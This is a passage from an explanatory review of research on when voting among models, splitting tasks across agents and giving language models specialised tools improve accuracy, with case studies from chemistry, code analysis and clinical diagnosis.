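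Voting among models cannot produce a correct answer that none of them gives. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, expresses the maximum accuracy as 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In one test, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so neither voting nor choosing the best model for each problem could have scored above 94.8%. Estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together put β at only about 2%, although 17 problems are too few to measure β precisely.

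The limit applies only to systems that choose among the models' own answers. A system that also uses a drug database can exceed it, because the database can supply an answer that no model gave. For the same reason, a calculator is usually a better check on a model's arithmetic than a second model is.

### When the steps themselves are wrong

A system can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it has the wrong list of steps. If *q* is the chance that the list is right, the chance of success is at most *q* times the product of the step reliabilities. With a *q* of 0.8, the chance of success for the review with modules falls from 0.71 to at most 0.57, and even with perfect modules it couldn't exceed 0.8. If the list for the man of 70 omits an interaction check, the system arrives at 150 mg however carefully it calculates his clearance.

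Returning to an earlier point doesn't help if the agents then repeat a faulty plan. In 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

Direct prompting carries the same risk, because the model has to choose a method as it writes its answer. A developer who fixes the steps in advance can remove much of that risk for ordinary patients, but may increase it for a patient whose case needs a different procedure.

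### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested extreme splitting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose correct steps they already knew. The player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. When earlier tests asked leading models for the full list of moves, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

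The researchers' system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a small general model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. To have a 95% chance of finishing without an error, such a system must make no more than about one error in 20 million moves. GPT-4.1 mini's individual answers were wrong far more often than that.

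MAKER closes the gap by voting. For each move, it collects answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose the votes are independent, each is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. If *p* is above 0.5, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

| Accuracy of one answer | Lead required (*k*) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
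|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 0.35 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without a single wrong move.

The cost stays manageable because requiring a lead of one more vote makes errors much rarer. At an accuracy of 0.999, each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 1,000, so a task 1,000 times longer needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, and the total cost grows in proportion to *s* × ln *s*. Most moves also need only the minimum number of votes. In the full run, the number of undecided moves fell steeply after the third round, although one move took 18 rounds.

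The expected cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call. If each move has a 99.9% chance of being right, an answer covering 1,000 moves would be completely right only 37% of the time. For much longer stretches, two answers would almost never match.

MAKER also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average much, but discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. This matters because independent votes can outweigh an occasional error but not one that keeps recurring on the same move.

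### Where step-by-step voting breaks down

A medicines review lacks several features that made this possible. Every call in the experiment included the strategy, so the result shows that a model can carry out known steps, not that it can find them. The researchers also knew the correct move from every position, so they could measure *p* on a sample and choose *k* before paying for the full run. They could count votes by looking for identical moves, whereas two doctors can describe the same diagnosis in different words. The researchers acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle, so a real system would use a tool.

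In the puzzle, the current position contains everything needed to choose the next move. A doctor choosing a dose, however, may need a remark in a note from three years ago, and whoever splits the task has to know in advance that the remark matters. Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let agents vote on how to divide a problem. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but that task still has a known procedure.

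Voting can fail even when the procedure is known. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and had it choose each move in a separate call, using the same voting rule with a lead of three.

| Pieces on each side | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
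| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

The method worked for more than a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed within 195 in Checkers Jumping. The two experiments used different models, but the results differed mainly because the errors in Checkers Jumping were concentrated in a few moves. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi was about equally easy, while Checkers Jumping had mostly easy moves and a few that o4-mini got wrong more than half the time, usually because it left out one piece from a long row of identical pieces.

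When the most common answer is wrong, more votes make the result worse. At an accuracy of 0.4, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning under the formula if the required lead is three votes, and 2% if it is ten. Repeated runs would agree with one another more often, but on the wrong move.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, restores some of the context that splitting removed. When the votes on a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The system then votes among the versions of the disputed move in these plans. Models sometimes got a hard move right when they started from an earlier position, but wrong when they started at that move. With 13 pieces on each side, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

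### What a message leaves out

The success of LEAD points to a more general objection to splitting. A single agent can go back to anything it has read, while an agent that receives a message has only what the sender included. Kim and colleagues call this drawback of compressing a shared context into messages a "coordination tax".

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the argument precise and support it with a comparison at equal budgets. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from that context. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

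I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I(*Y*; *C*) measures how much the context reveals about the answer. The reasoning is simple. An agent with the full context could always write the message itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done with it. The best possible decision from the context is therefore at least as good as the best possible decision from the message.

In the dosing case, suppose one agent reads the record and tells another that the patient has "moderately reduced kidney function". The summary is accurate, but the second agent can't tell from it whether the clearance is 50 or 52, which an agent with the whole record could check. Because the patient takes dronedarone, his dose should be 75 mg if the clearance is 50 and 150 mg if it is 52.

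The theorem assumes that a model makes the best possible use of its context, but irrelevant text can distract a model, as it did GPT 5.4 in the document-editing tests. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that if a single agent loses track of enough of its context, a message that picks out the right facts can lead to a better decision than the full record.

The theorem also covers only messages written from the existing context. A drug database or a trained predictor can add information that the context lacks. A calculator adds none, because the man's age, weight and creatinine already determine the formula's result, but it does the arithmetic more reliably than a language model. The argument therefore counts mainly against dividing one line of reasoning among several agents, and much less against giving one agent better tools.

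Developers can also reduce the loss by passing on the measurements behind a summary. "Clearance 50 mL/min, from today's creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL" is hardly longer than "moderately reduced kidney function", and it gives the next agent the number that determines the dose.

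## When do specialised tools improve results in chemistry and engineering?

Long before general models appeared, chemists had good programs for naming molecules, predicting reactions and estimating properties, but each had its own input format and took time to learn. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) connected 18 tools to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, and called the system ChemCrow. The tools included web search, a reaction predictor and a robotic laboratory. GPT-4 selected which tool to call and how to use the result.

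A panel of chemists graded answers from ChemCrow and from GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks, which included planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining how reactions work. GPT-4 alone was told to act as an expert chemist. The panel judged the answers on correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness, and strongly preferred ChemCrow's. GPT-4 alone did better only on a few easy tasks, such as planning a route to paracetamol, where it could rely on memory.

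When a second copy of GPT-4 was used as a judge, it rated GPT-4 alone more highly on average than GPT-4 with tools, usually because the answers were fluent and looked complete. The chemists preferred the answers produced with tools and found factual errors throughout those from GPT-4 alone. Bran and colleagues concluded that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer.

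Fourteen tasks are too few to show how often such a system is right, and preferring one answer to another doesn't mean either is correct. The later studies below mostly use questions with known answers, which a program can check.

### Large gains on specialised tasks, losses on exams

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built an improved version of ChemCrow with 29 tools and tested it in late 2024 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best general models of the time. For specialised work, they used 50 questions from each of the 14 kinds of task in SMolInstruct, a collection of tasks involving molecules and reactions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of these kinds of task. The middle column shows results for the best specialised programs, working without a language model.

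| Task | GPT-4o alone | Claude alone | Specialised program alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a molecule's systematic name | 0 | 2 | 54 | 70 | 70 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 22 | 78 | 78 | 80 |
| Work back from a product to its ingredients (retrosynthesis) | 0 | 0 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44 | 62 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
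| Predict toxicity | 36 | 50 | 90 | 82 | 58 |

The specialised programs in the middle column account for most of the gains. On reactions and retrosynthesis, the agents scored almost exactly the same as a specialised predictor alone. The language model interpreted the request and passed the molecule to the right program, which is useful to a chemist but does not improve accuracy. The agents did beat the specialised program at naming molecules, probably because their naming tool could also look molecules up in databases.

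These tools were also unusually well matched to the tests, because Yu and colleagues trained several of the predictors on SMolInstruct's own training examples, though not on its test questions. An off-the-shelf predictor that a company connects to a general model will probably match the company's tasks less closely.

On chemistry exams, the same tools usually lowered the score. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

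| Exam | Questions | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and college) | 70 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench (college calculations) | 223 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA (graduate level) | 93 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

Claude improved on SciBench largely because it often used Python for the calculations. GPT-4o had the same tool and gained nothing.

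The losses are less certain than the gains on specialised tasks. GPT-4o's drop on MMLU amounts to about seven questions out of 70. The team had also removed questions that every model answered correctly in a trial, which makes any difference between systems look larger than it would on the full exam. The losses also depended on the prompt. With five worked examples, Claude with tools rose from 70.0% to 82.9% on MMLU and overtook Claude alone, which scored 78.6% when it was also given examples. GPT-4o with tools rose to 75.7% but stayed behind GPT-4o alone, at 79.0%.

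### Why the tools helped in one case and not the other

A chemist helped the team classify the GPT-4o agent's errors. Over 99% of the 102 errors on the specialised tasks came from the tools, mostly from wrong predictions by neural networks. On MMLU, over 90% of the 64 errors were reasoning errors by the language model.

One of the exam questions concerns nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that identifies atoms by the frequencies at which they respond in a magnetic field. Two carbon-13 signals lie at 128.4 and 77.2 parts per million on a 600 MHz instrument, and the question asks for the difference between their frequencies. The agent had Python calculate

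(128.4 − 77.2) × 600 = 30,720 Hz

and answered 30.7 kHz. The multiplication is correct, but the 600 MHz refers to hydrogen. Carbon-13 responds at about a quarter of that frequency, so the answer is about 7.7 kHz. Python had no means of detecting the mistake, because the agent had already left out the relevant fact when it wrote the sum.

Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts a model from the question. They didn't test this directly, but the improvement from worked examples is consistent with it.

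Some of the tool errors are debatable. In one case, a predictor estimated a 7.85% chance that the drug paricalcitol was toxic. The agent then checked PubChem, a public database of chemicals, which listed the drug as fatal if swallowed. The agent answered that the drug was a hazardous substance, but the benchmark's answer was that it was not. The researchers blamed inconsistent tools, but the agent's answer seems reasonable given the wording of the question. The predictor and the database measured different things, and neither output made that clear.

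### Repeating the comparison with newer models

General models have since learned to do some of this work without tools. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) gave several models 816 questions about molecules, with no tools to help. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, got 50–57% right at their highest settings, while non-reasoning models got 3–7%. The reasoning models also wrote correct systematic names for 29–44% of molecules. GPT-4o had scored zero on that task in late 2024, but under stricter grading. The 2025 test accepted any name that a program could convert back into the right structure.

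Specialised models seem to have kept their advantage longer in reaction prediction. In *ChemDIRT* (2026), a benchmark published in August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna gave exactly the right product for about 6% of reactions and the right ingredients for 3%. ChemDFM-R, a model trained on chemistry, scored 68% and 50%. This comparison used only one general model and 100 questions of each kind, so it isn't conclusive, but a specialised predictor could clearly still improve results.

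The broadest recent comparison is *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which has 1,078 tasks in six areas of chemical research, such as designing molecules, running simulations and identifying substances from measurements. Fixed programs grade the results. *Crucible* tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as single agents with 75 chemistry tools, then repeated every task with the tools switched off.

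All 14 models did far better with tools. The best, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI, rose from 23.9% of the available credit to 54.5%, and the weakest, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, rose from 14.8% to 30.2%. Seventy of the 1,078 tasks are nearly impossible without tools because the agent has to run experiments or produce simulation files, but these account for at most 3 points of GLM-5.3's 31-point gain. The test didn't give models the same budget with and without tools, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps an agent takes. It also included none of the leading closed models.

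In Crucible, tools widened the gap between the best and worst models from 11 points to 24. In the 2024 test, GPT-4o and Claude scored almost the same on most specialised tasks once they had tools. One call to the right predictor usually produced the answer in that test, whereas Crucible often requires the model to choose a method, set it up and decide whether to accept the result.

In two tests, agents with the same software had to calculate the energy difference between two forms of a molecule to within 1 kilocalorie per mole, using limited computing time. GLM-5.3 began with fast calculations, timed one slower calculation at 58 seconds, and planned the rest of its ten minutes around that. It answered −4.8, against a reference value of −5.44. On a different pair of molecules, MiMo-V2.6-Flash started with the slowest method and used up its five minutes before any calculation finished. It submitted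 an estimate of +7.0, against a reference value of −4.8.

The tools helped little with predicting a reaction's yield, the share of the theoretical maximum product that a chemist obtains. Predicting a yield of 83% every time would have scored 26% on these tasks, and no model beat that. In one case, GLM-5.3 dismissed as speculative the idea that an additive might poison the catalyst and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%. Crucible's synthesis tools find and check routes, but their underlying software does not predict yields, so the models had to rely on general expectations.

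Scores for multi-step retrosynthesis were also low, between 3% and 31%, partly because a route had to match the one in a patent. The two DeepSeek models lost credit more often for routes that differed from the patent's than for unusable ones.

Prior knowledge sometimes hindered the agents even when they could see experimental results. In one group of tasks, they chose which reaction conditions to test and received the measured yields. The three models with the best overall scores tended to start with two particular catalyst components and rarely tried a third, which had the highest average yield in most of the tasks. Ling-3.0-Flash, twelfth of the 14 models overall, chose experiments best. On seven design tasks that had no solution, the agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that nothing could meet the requirements.

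Training a model to use a particular set of tools may reduce such problems. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a chemistry agent built on a model with only 8 billion parameters scored 91.8% on single-turn tasks, beating ChemCrow as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 running in ReAct loops. Since those competitors were also agents, the result is better evidence of how well a model uses tools than of whether giving it tools helps.

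### Running a simulator

Water chemistry provides a cleaner test of what exact computation adds. PHREEQC is a widely used program that calculates, for example, which minerals will dissolve in or settle out of groundwater. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions based on 21 simulated situations. An agent with the simulator has to write an input file, run the program, find the right number in the output and choose one of four options. The researchers returned the output either as an outline from which the agent could request sections or as the text itself, cut to 100,000 characters if necessary.

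| Model | Direct answer (%) | Step-by-step reasoning (%) | Simulator, outline (%) | Simulator, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5 | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

The three strongest agents raised their scores by a factor of roughly two or more. PHREEQC also produced the answer key, so the test measures whether an agent can operate the simulator, not whether the simulator's results match real groundwater.

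Zhang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning can't replace the simulator, but the models they tested reasoned only briefly. Step-by-step reasoning increased Claude Sonnet 4.6's output 140-fold, to 225,000 tokens for all 200 questions, or about 1,100 per question. GPT-5.1 wrote about 290 per question. Current models can reason for far longer, and the study doesn't show how they would do with a budget comparable to the agent's. Still, some of these simulations involve many linked equations, which PHREEQC solves exactly and a model would be slow to solve as text.

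For the weaker models, the format of the output mattered almost as much as the tool. When given the outline, Gemini 3 Flash often used up its 24 steps looking for the right section and never answered. Its score doubled when it had the text in its context instead. The stronger models used fewer tokens with the outline and were no less accurate.

Every agent also got some questions wrong that the same model had answered correctly without the simulator. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 97 correct answers and lost 14, while GPT-5.1 gained 62 and lost 32. Most of these losses look like ordinary failures to operate the simulator on questions the model had never really known how to answer, although the researchers treat them as harm done by tool use. Guessing alone would get about 50 of the 200 questions right, so many of the original correct answers were probably lucky. If so, an agent should do about as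 well on the questions its model originally got right as on the whole test, and it did. Claude Opus 4.6 with the simulator got 83% of those questions right, against 84% overall. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 65% and 73%, and for each of the other three models in this analysis the two figures were within about five points of each other.

### How much should the model do?

A tool can take over a single calculation or most of a task. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) varied this division of work in static analysis, which checks code for faults without running it. The static analysis tool Joern turns code into a graph that engineers can search with a specialised query language. Few engineers know the language, and few examples of it appear in models' training data.

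In the first of three designs, the model wrote the query itself, using a syntax guide and examples in its prompt. In the second, it filled in a fixed form, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. In the third, it worked as an agent with five analysis tools and up to ten steps.

In the second design, for example, the model handles the request "trace how user input reaches the database query in processOrder" by entering "data flow" as the query type, a parameter of processOrder as the starting point and a call to "execute" as the end point. This still requires knowing that Java programs usually run database queries through a method with that name, but it requires no knowledge of Joern's syntax.

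Narasimhan wrote 20 requests about two real Java projects and ran each three times with four open-weight models. He counted an answer as correct if it matched the result of a query he had written and checked.

| Model | Writes the query (%) | Fills in a form (%) | Agent with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 | Excluded |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
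| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 |

The form worked best for every model. For Qwen 2.5 72B, almost all of the gain came from questions about how data moves through a program, where accuracy rose from 33.3% to 71.4%. The form suited these questions because it had separate fields for the start and end of the path. It made no difference on requests that combined several kinds of analysis. The two small models gained less because they often filled in the form wrongly. As a result, 35% of Qwen 2.5 7B's attempts and 47% of Llama 3.1 8B's failed before reaching Joern.

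The agent did worst even though it used about eight times as many tokens as the form on average. It sometimes misread a long list of results, kept exploring without reaching an answer, or found the right result and then reported it incorrectly. With Qwen 2.5 72B, it solved six of the 20 tasks at least once, all of which the form also solved. Narasimhan excluded the Llama 3.3 70B agent because 36 of its 60 runs failed for technical reasons.

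The design of the study favours the form in two ways. Narasimhan wrote the code behind it to cover every task in the benchmark, whereas real users would make requests that don't fit. The agent also had to report its findings as text, which made a formatting mismatch more likely. More lenient grading raised the Qwen 2.5 72B agent to 35.0%, still the lowest of the three designs. The sample is also small, and because the model settings allowed little variation between runs, 60 runs provide only slightly more evidence than 20. All four models date from 2024, and a current one might write the queries correctly or get much more out of the agent's tools.

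Agents have had similar trouble in chemistry with a calculation that code could mostly do. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) tests how well models calculate the cost of a reaction's ingredients per gram of product. An agent can identify each chemical, search a saved database of 230,775 supplier quotes, calculate molecular weights and do arithmetic. The best agent, using Qwen3.5-Plus, came within 25% of the right cost for 50.6% of reactions, compared with 66.9% for people.

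Accuracy averaged 42% for one-step reactions, 29% for two-step and 16% for three-step. Qwen3.5-Plus made 52% more tool calls in failed runs than in successful ones, and many of the extra calls were repeated price searches. Two models trained on chemistry, ChemDFM and ChemLLM, recognised the ingredients well but almost never called the tools, and neither priced any reaction to within 25%.

The paper calls tool access "necessary but insufficient". Its evidence that tools are necessary is the poor scores of models that made few calls, since no model was run with the tools removed. The claim is still plausible, because the prompts contained no prices. An ordinary program calculated every correct answer by choosing the smallest pack that held enough of each chemical and adding up the prices. A laboratory could use a language model to read the reaction and identify the chemicals, then leave the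 rest to such a program, much as Narasimhan's second design did for code analysis.

### Untested claims about tool design

TADI (Lu, 2026) is a system that answers questions about oil-well drilling using records from the Volve field in the North Sea, including 1,759 daily drilling reports. GPT-5.4 mini chooses among 12 tools, which together contain about 2,800 lines of drilling logic. One tool identifies the phases of a drilling campaign from changes in the diameter of the hole. In a recorded run, it divided a well into three phases, and the model then retrieved the daily reports for each phase and wrote the explanation.

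The paper concludes that the design of its tools, rather than the size of the model, is the main reason for the quality of its answers. It supports this with three case studies, and with five ablations and two simpler baselines that Lu did not run. Lu describes the outcomes given for these ablations and baselines as "qualitative expectations rather than executed benchmark results". The tables' ratings are therefore predictions, including the "severe" or "moderate" effect of removing a component and the high accuracy of the full system.

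Lu also did not score the system on its 130 test questions. He ran 95 automated tests, which check that the software reads files and that the tools return the expected output, but not that the final answers are correct. A proposed "evidence grounding score" gives credit for including a measurement, quoting a drilling report and using the required section headings, so a wrong answer could earn full marks.

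TADI may well work as described, since a program that recognises drilling phases is more dependable than a model that has to generate a new method each time. But comparing it with a model without access to the records would mainly show the value of the records. Lu lists a more useful ablation, which would replace the 12 tools with one that runs database queries. The agent would keep all the structured data but lose the built-in drilling logic. Also running that version with a larger model would test the claim about model size.

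### What the helpful tools have in common

The largest gains came where the model alone was poor and the tool was much better, as the break-even condition predicts. GPT-4o predicted 12% of reaction products correctly and the specialised program 78%, so the program would have helped even if GPT-4o had called it correctly only one time in six. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o alone was already right 80.5% of the time, so even a faultless tool would have helped only if GPT-4o had called it correctly more than 80.5% of the time.

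The helpful tools also did the difficult part of the task. A reaction predictor takes a molecule already in the question and returns something close to the final answer. In the NMR question, the multiplication was easy, and no tool supplied the missing fact about carbon-13. PHREEQC does the hard calculation, but the agent still has to describe the water sample correctly and find the right line of output, which explains why stronger models benefited more.

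General-purpose tools often do less of the difficult work than specialised ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) gave models web search and a code interpreter for 1,116 science questions that involved images. Accuracy rose in all 11 comparisons, but the gains varied. Qwen3.8 Flash gained 8.9 points, from 36.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon gained 1.2 points, from 54.9% to 56.1%, a net gain of about 13 questions.

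## What do the comparisons in medicine show?

Three medical studies seem to disagree about whether specialised systems beat general models. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that connecting GPT-4 to image models, databases and a medical library nearly tripled its score on cancer cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 played a panel of five doctors. One version of the panel cut the cost of medical tests by more than two-thirds but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) found that three general models with web search did better than two commercial products built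 for doctors.

These results are compatible, because each study varied something different.

| Study | General model | Specialised system | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology agent | GPT-4 with the written case | GPT-4 with image models, databases and a medical library | Data |
| Panel of doctors (MAI-DxO) | o3 with a short prompt | o3 playing five roles | Procedure, and instructions about cost |
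| Products for doctors | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with search | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI | Underlying model, sources and interface |

### An oncology agent with access to scans

Ferber and colleagues invented 20 patient cases, most involving cancers of the digestive system. Each case had a written history, one or two slices from a CT or MRI scan, and a question with several parts. Some also had microscope images of tumour tissue.

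The agent used a January 2024 version of GPT-4. It could call a vision model that writes reports on scans. It could also call MedSAM, a program that outlines a tumour so that its area can be measured. Three image classifiers predicted genetic features of a tumour from a tissue slide. The agent also had a calculator, Google, PubMed (an index of medical research) and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them. A fixed final step searched about 6,800 medical documents and added the most relevant passages to the prompt.

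For one patient, the agent ran MedSAM on scans from two dates, divided one tumour area by the other and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. An oncologist needs to know this to judge whether the treatment is working.

The researchers listed 109 statements that good answers to the 20 cases should contain, such as a specific combination of drugs. Four clinicians with oncology expertise then checked the answers. GPT-4 alone covered 33 of the statements (30.3%), and the agent covered 95 (87.2%).

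GPT-4 alone used the same settings as the agent and reasoned step by step, but it had no tools or retrieval. The agent received images only through its tools, so GPT-4 alone apparently saw neither the scans nor the tissue slides. In some cases it replied that it couldn't solve the problem and offered a hypothetical answer, which was reasonable without the scan. In others it wrongly assumed that the cancer had progressed or disappeared.

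Access to the images could therefore explain much of the gain, but the published totals don't show how much. The agent's 62 additional statements could also have come from the mutation database, the medical library or the extra computation. The main results cover GPT-4 alone and the complete agent, but no versions with only some of the modules.

The design of the cases suggests that missing data mattered a lot. The researchers counted 64 tool uses as necessary, about three per patient, usually because the model needed the output to continue. One missing result could also lead the model to miss several statements, since the right treatment depends on whether the tumour has grown and which mutations it has.

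A fairer baseline would have received the same findings in writing, from the radiology and laboratory reports that hospitals normally have. The difference between that baseline and the agent would show what the medical library and the remaining tools added. Many current general models also accept images, so they can be given the scan itself when prompted directly.

The study provides better evidence on whether a model can operate such tools. GPT-4 completed 56 of the 64 necessary tool uses and omitted the other eight. It also made two unnecessary calls, both of which failed. Two open-weight models did much worse with the same tools, often because they supplied invalid inputs. Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the necessary uses and Mixtral 8x7B completed 7.8%, so even a perfect image classifier would have been of little use to Mixtral.

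Coverage also doesn't measure what else an answer contains. The clinicians divided the agent's answers into 245 statements and judged 223 correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful. They also checked 257 citations and found that 194, about three in four, supported the agent's statement, while 59 were irrelevant and 4 contradicted it.

The researchers ran each case only once, so the main result doesn't measure reliability. They also tested tool use on 15 variations of each patient's age, sex and origin. The agent's choices varied most in cases that required many tools, as one would expect if each additional call can introduce an error.

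Two other features of the study may have inflated the agent's results. The investigators knew which system had produced the answers they assessed. The tissue slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the public collection the researchers had used to train their mutation classifiers. Those classifiers might do worse on slides from an unfamiliar hospital.

### Giving doctors the same tools

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious agent called MIRA, this time against doctors who could obtain the same information.

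MIRA is an agent that works in a simulated hospital record system. It starts with the patient's main symptom, questions a second language model that plays the patient, and uses 11 tools to order examinations, tests, medicines and procedures. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, and one of its tools calls a stronger reasoning model, o1-preview, to plan the next steps. The 574 cases are based on the records of real patients at a Boston hospital and cover eight conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia.

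MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of these cases correctly. On a subset of 311 cases, it scored 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors who used the same tools through a screen. A second group of six doctors, four of them still in training, scored 71.1%.

MIRA collected more information than the board-certified physicians, although both had equal access to it. MIRA ordered 51.1% of the blood measurements that the hospital had originally taken, while the physicians ordered 28.3%. It also requested a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the physicians.

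The interface may explain part of that difference. To make the task harder, the researchers had removed the usual bundles of blood tests, so a doctor who wanted a standard panel had to select each test in it from a list of 246. A model can name 20 tests almost as easily as two. In an ordinary hospital system, where one click orders the whole panel, the doctors might have collected more results and made better diagnoses.

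MIRA's prescriptions are also relevant to the problem of the 70-year-old man and his dabigatran. A physician who reviewed prescriptions for 56 patients found no doses unsuited to their kidney function and no serious drug interactions. Of the 468 prescriptions, 457 had the correct numerical dose. This is a good result, but with only 56 patients, the true rate of kidney-dosing errors could still be about 5%.

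None of this shows whether GPT-4o needed to be an agent. A comparison with GPT-4o alone would have repeated the problem in the oncology study, because without the laboratory tool GPT-4o would have had no laboratory results. Removing the planning tool would be more informative, because it adds reasoning but no information about the patient. A newer model might plan just as well without it.

### One model playing five doctors

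Nori and colleagues at Microsoft came closer to testing the value of a procedure. Their benchmark, SDBench, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient, and the system being tested can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

A separate language model has the full case and gives the system only the information it requests. If the system orders a test that the original article doesn't mention, this model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the system was pursuing the wrong line of investigation. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. The researchers also estimate each case's cost from US test prices, plus $300 per visit.

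The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work. After a structured debate, the panel chooses the next action.

The model alone could request any medical data the panel receives. The panel adds a procedure and more computation, and one version also receives estimated prices and can cancel tests that would exceed a budget. The researchers tested several versions with o3.

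| Arrangement with o3 | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9 | $2,397 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

Out of 304 cases, the panel with a budget solved about four more than o3 alone. The panel without a budget solved about ten more than o3 alone, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Only combining several panels raised o3's accuracy significantly, with about 21 more correct diagnoses.

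In the combined version, several panels work through a case independently and another panel chooses the final diagnosis. The reported baseline is a single o3 run, so the extra accuracy could come from the repeated attempts as well as the roles. A suitable control would use several ordinary o3 runs and a final call to choose among their answers.

Computation cost about $0.15 per case, which the researchers reasonably treated as negligible beside thousands of dollars in tests. A hospital might well be willing to pay for the extra runs.

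Weaker models gained more from the roles. The panel without a budget raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models tested, and the gains were significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. Nori and colleagues suggest that the roles supply reasoning habits that weaker models lack, such as considering several diagnoses at once. Stronger models may do this without prompting.

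### Where the savings came from

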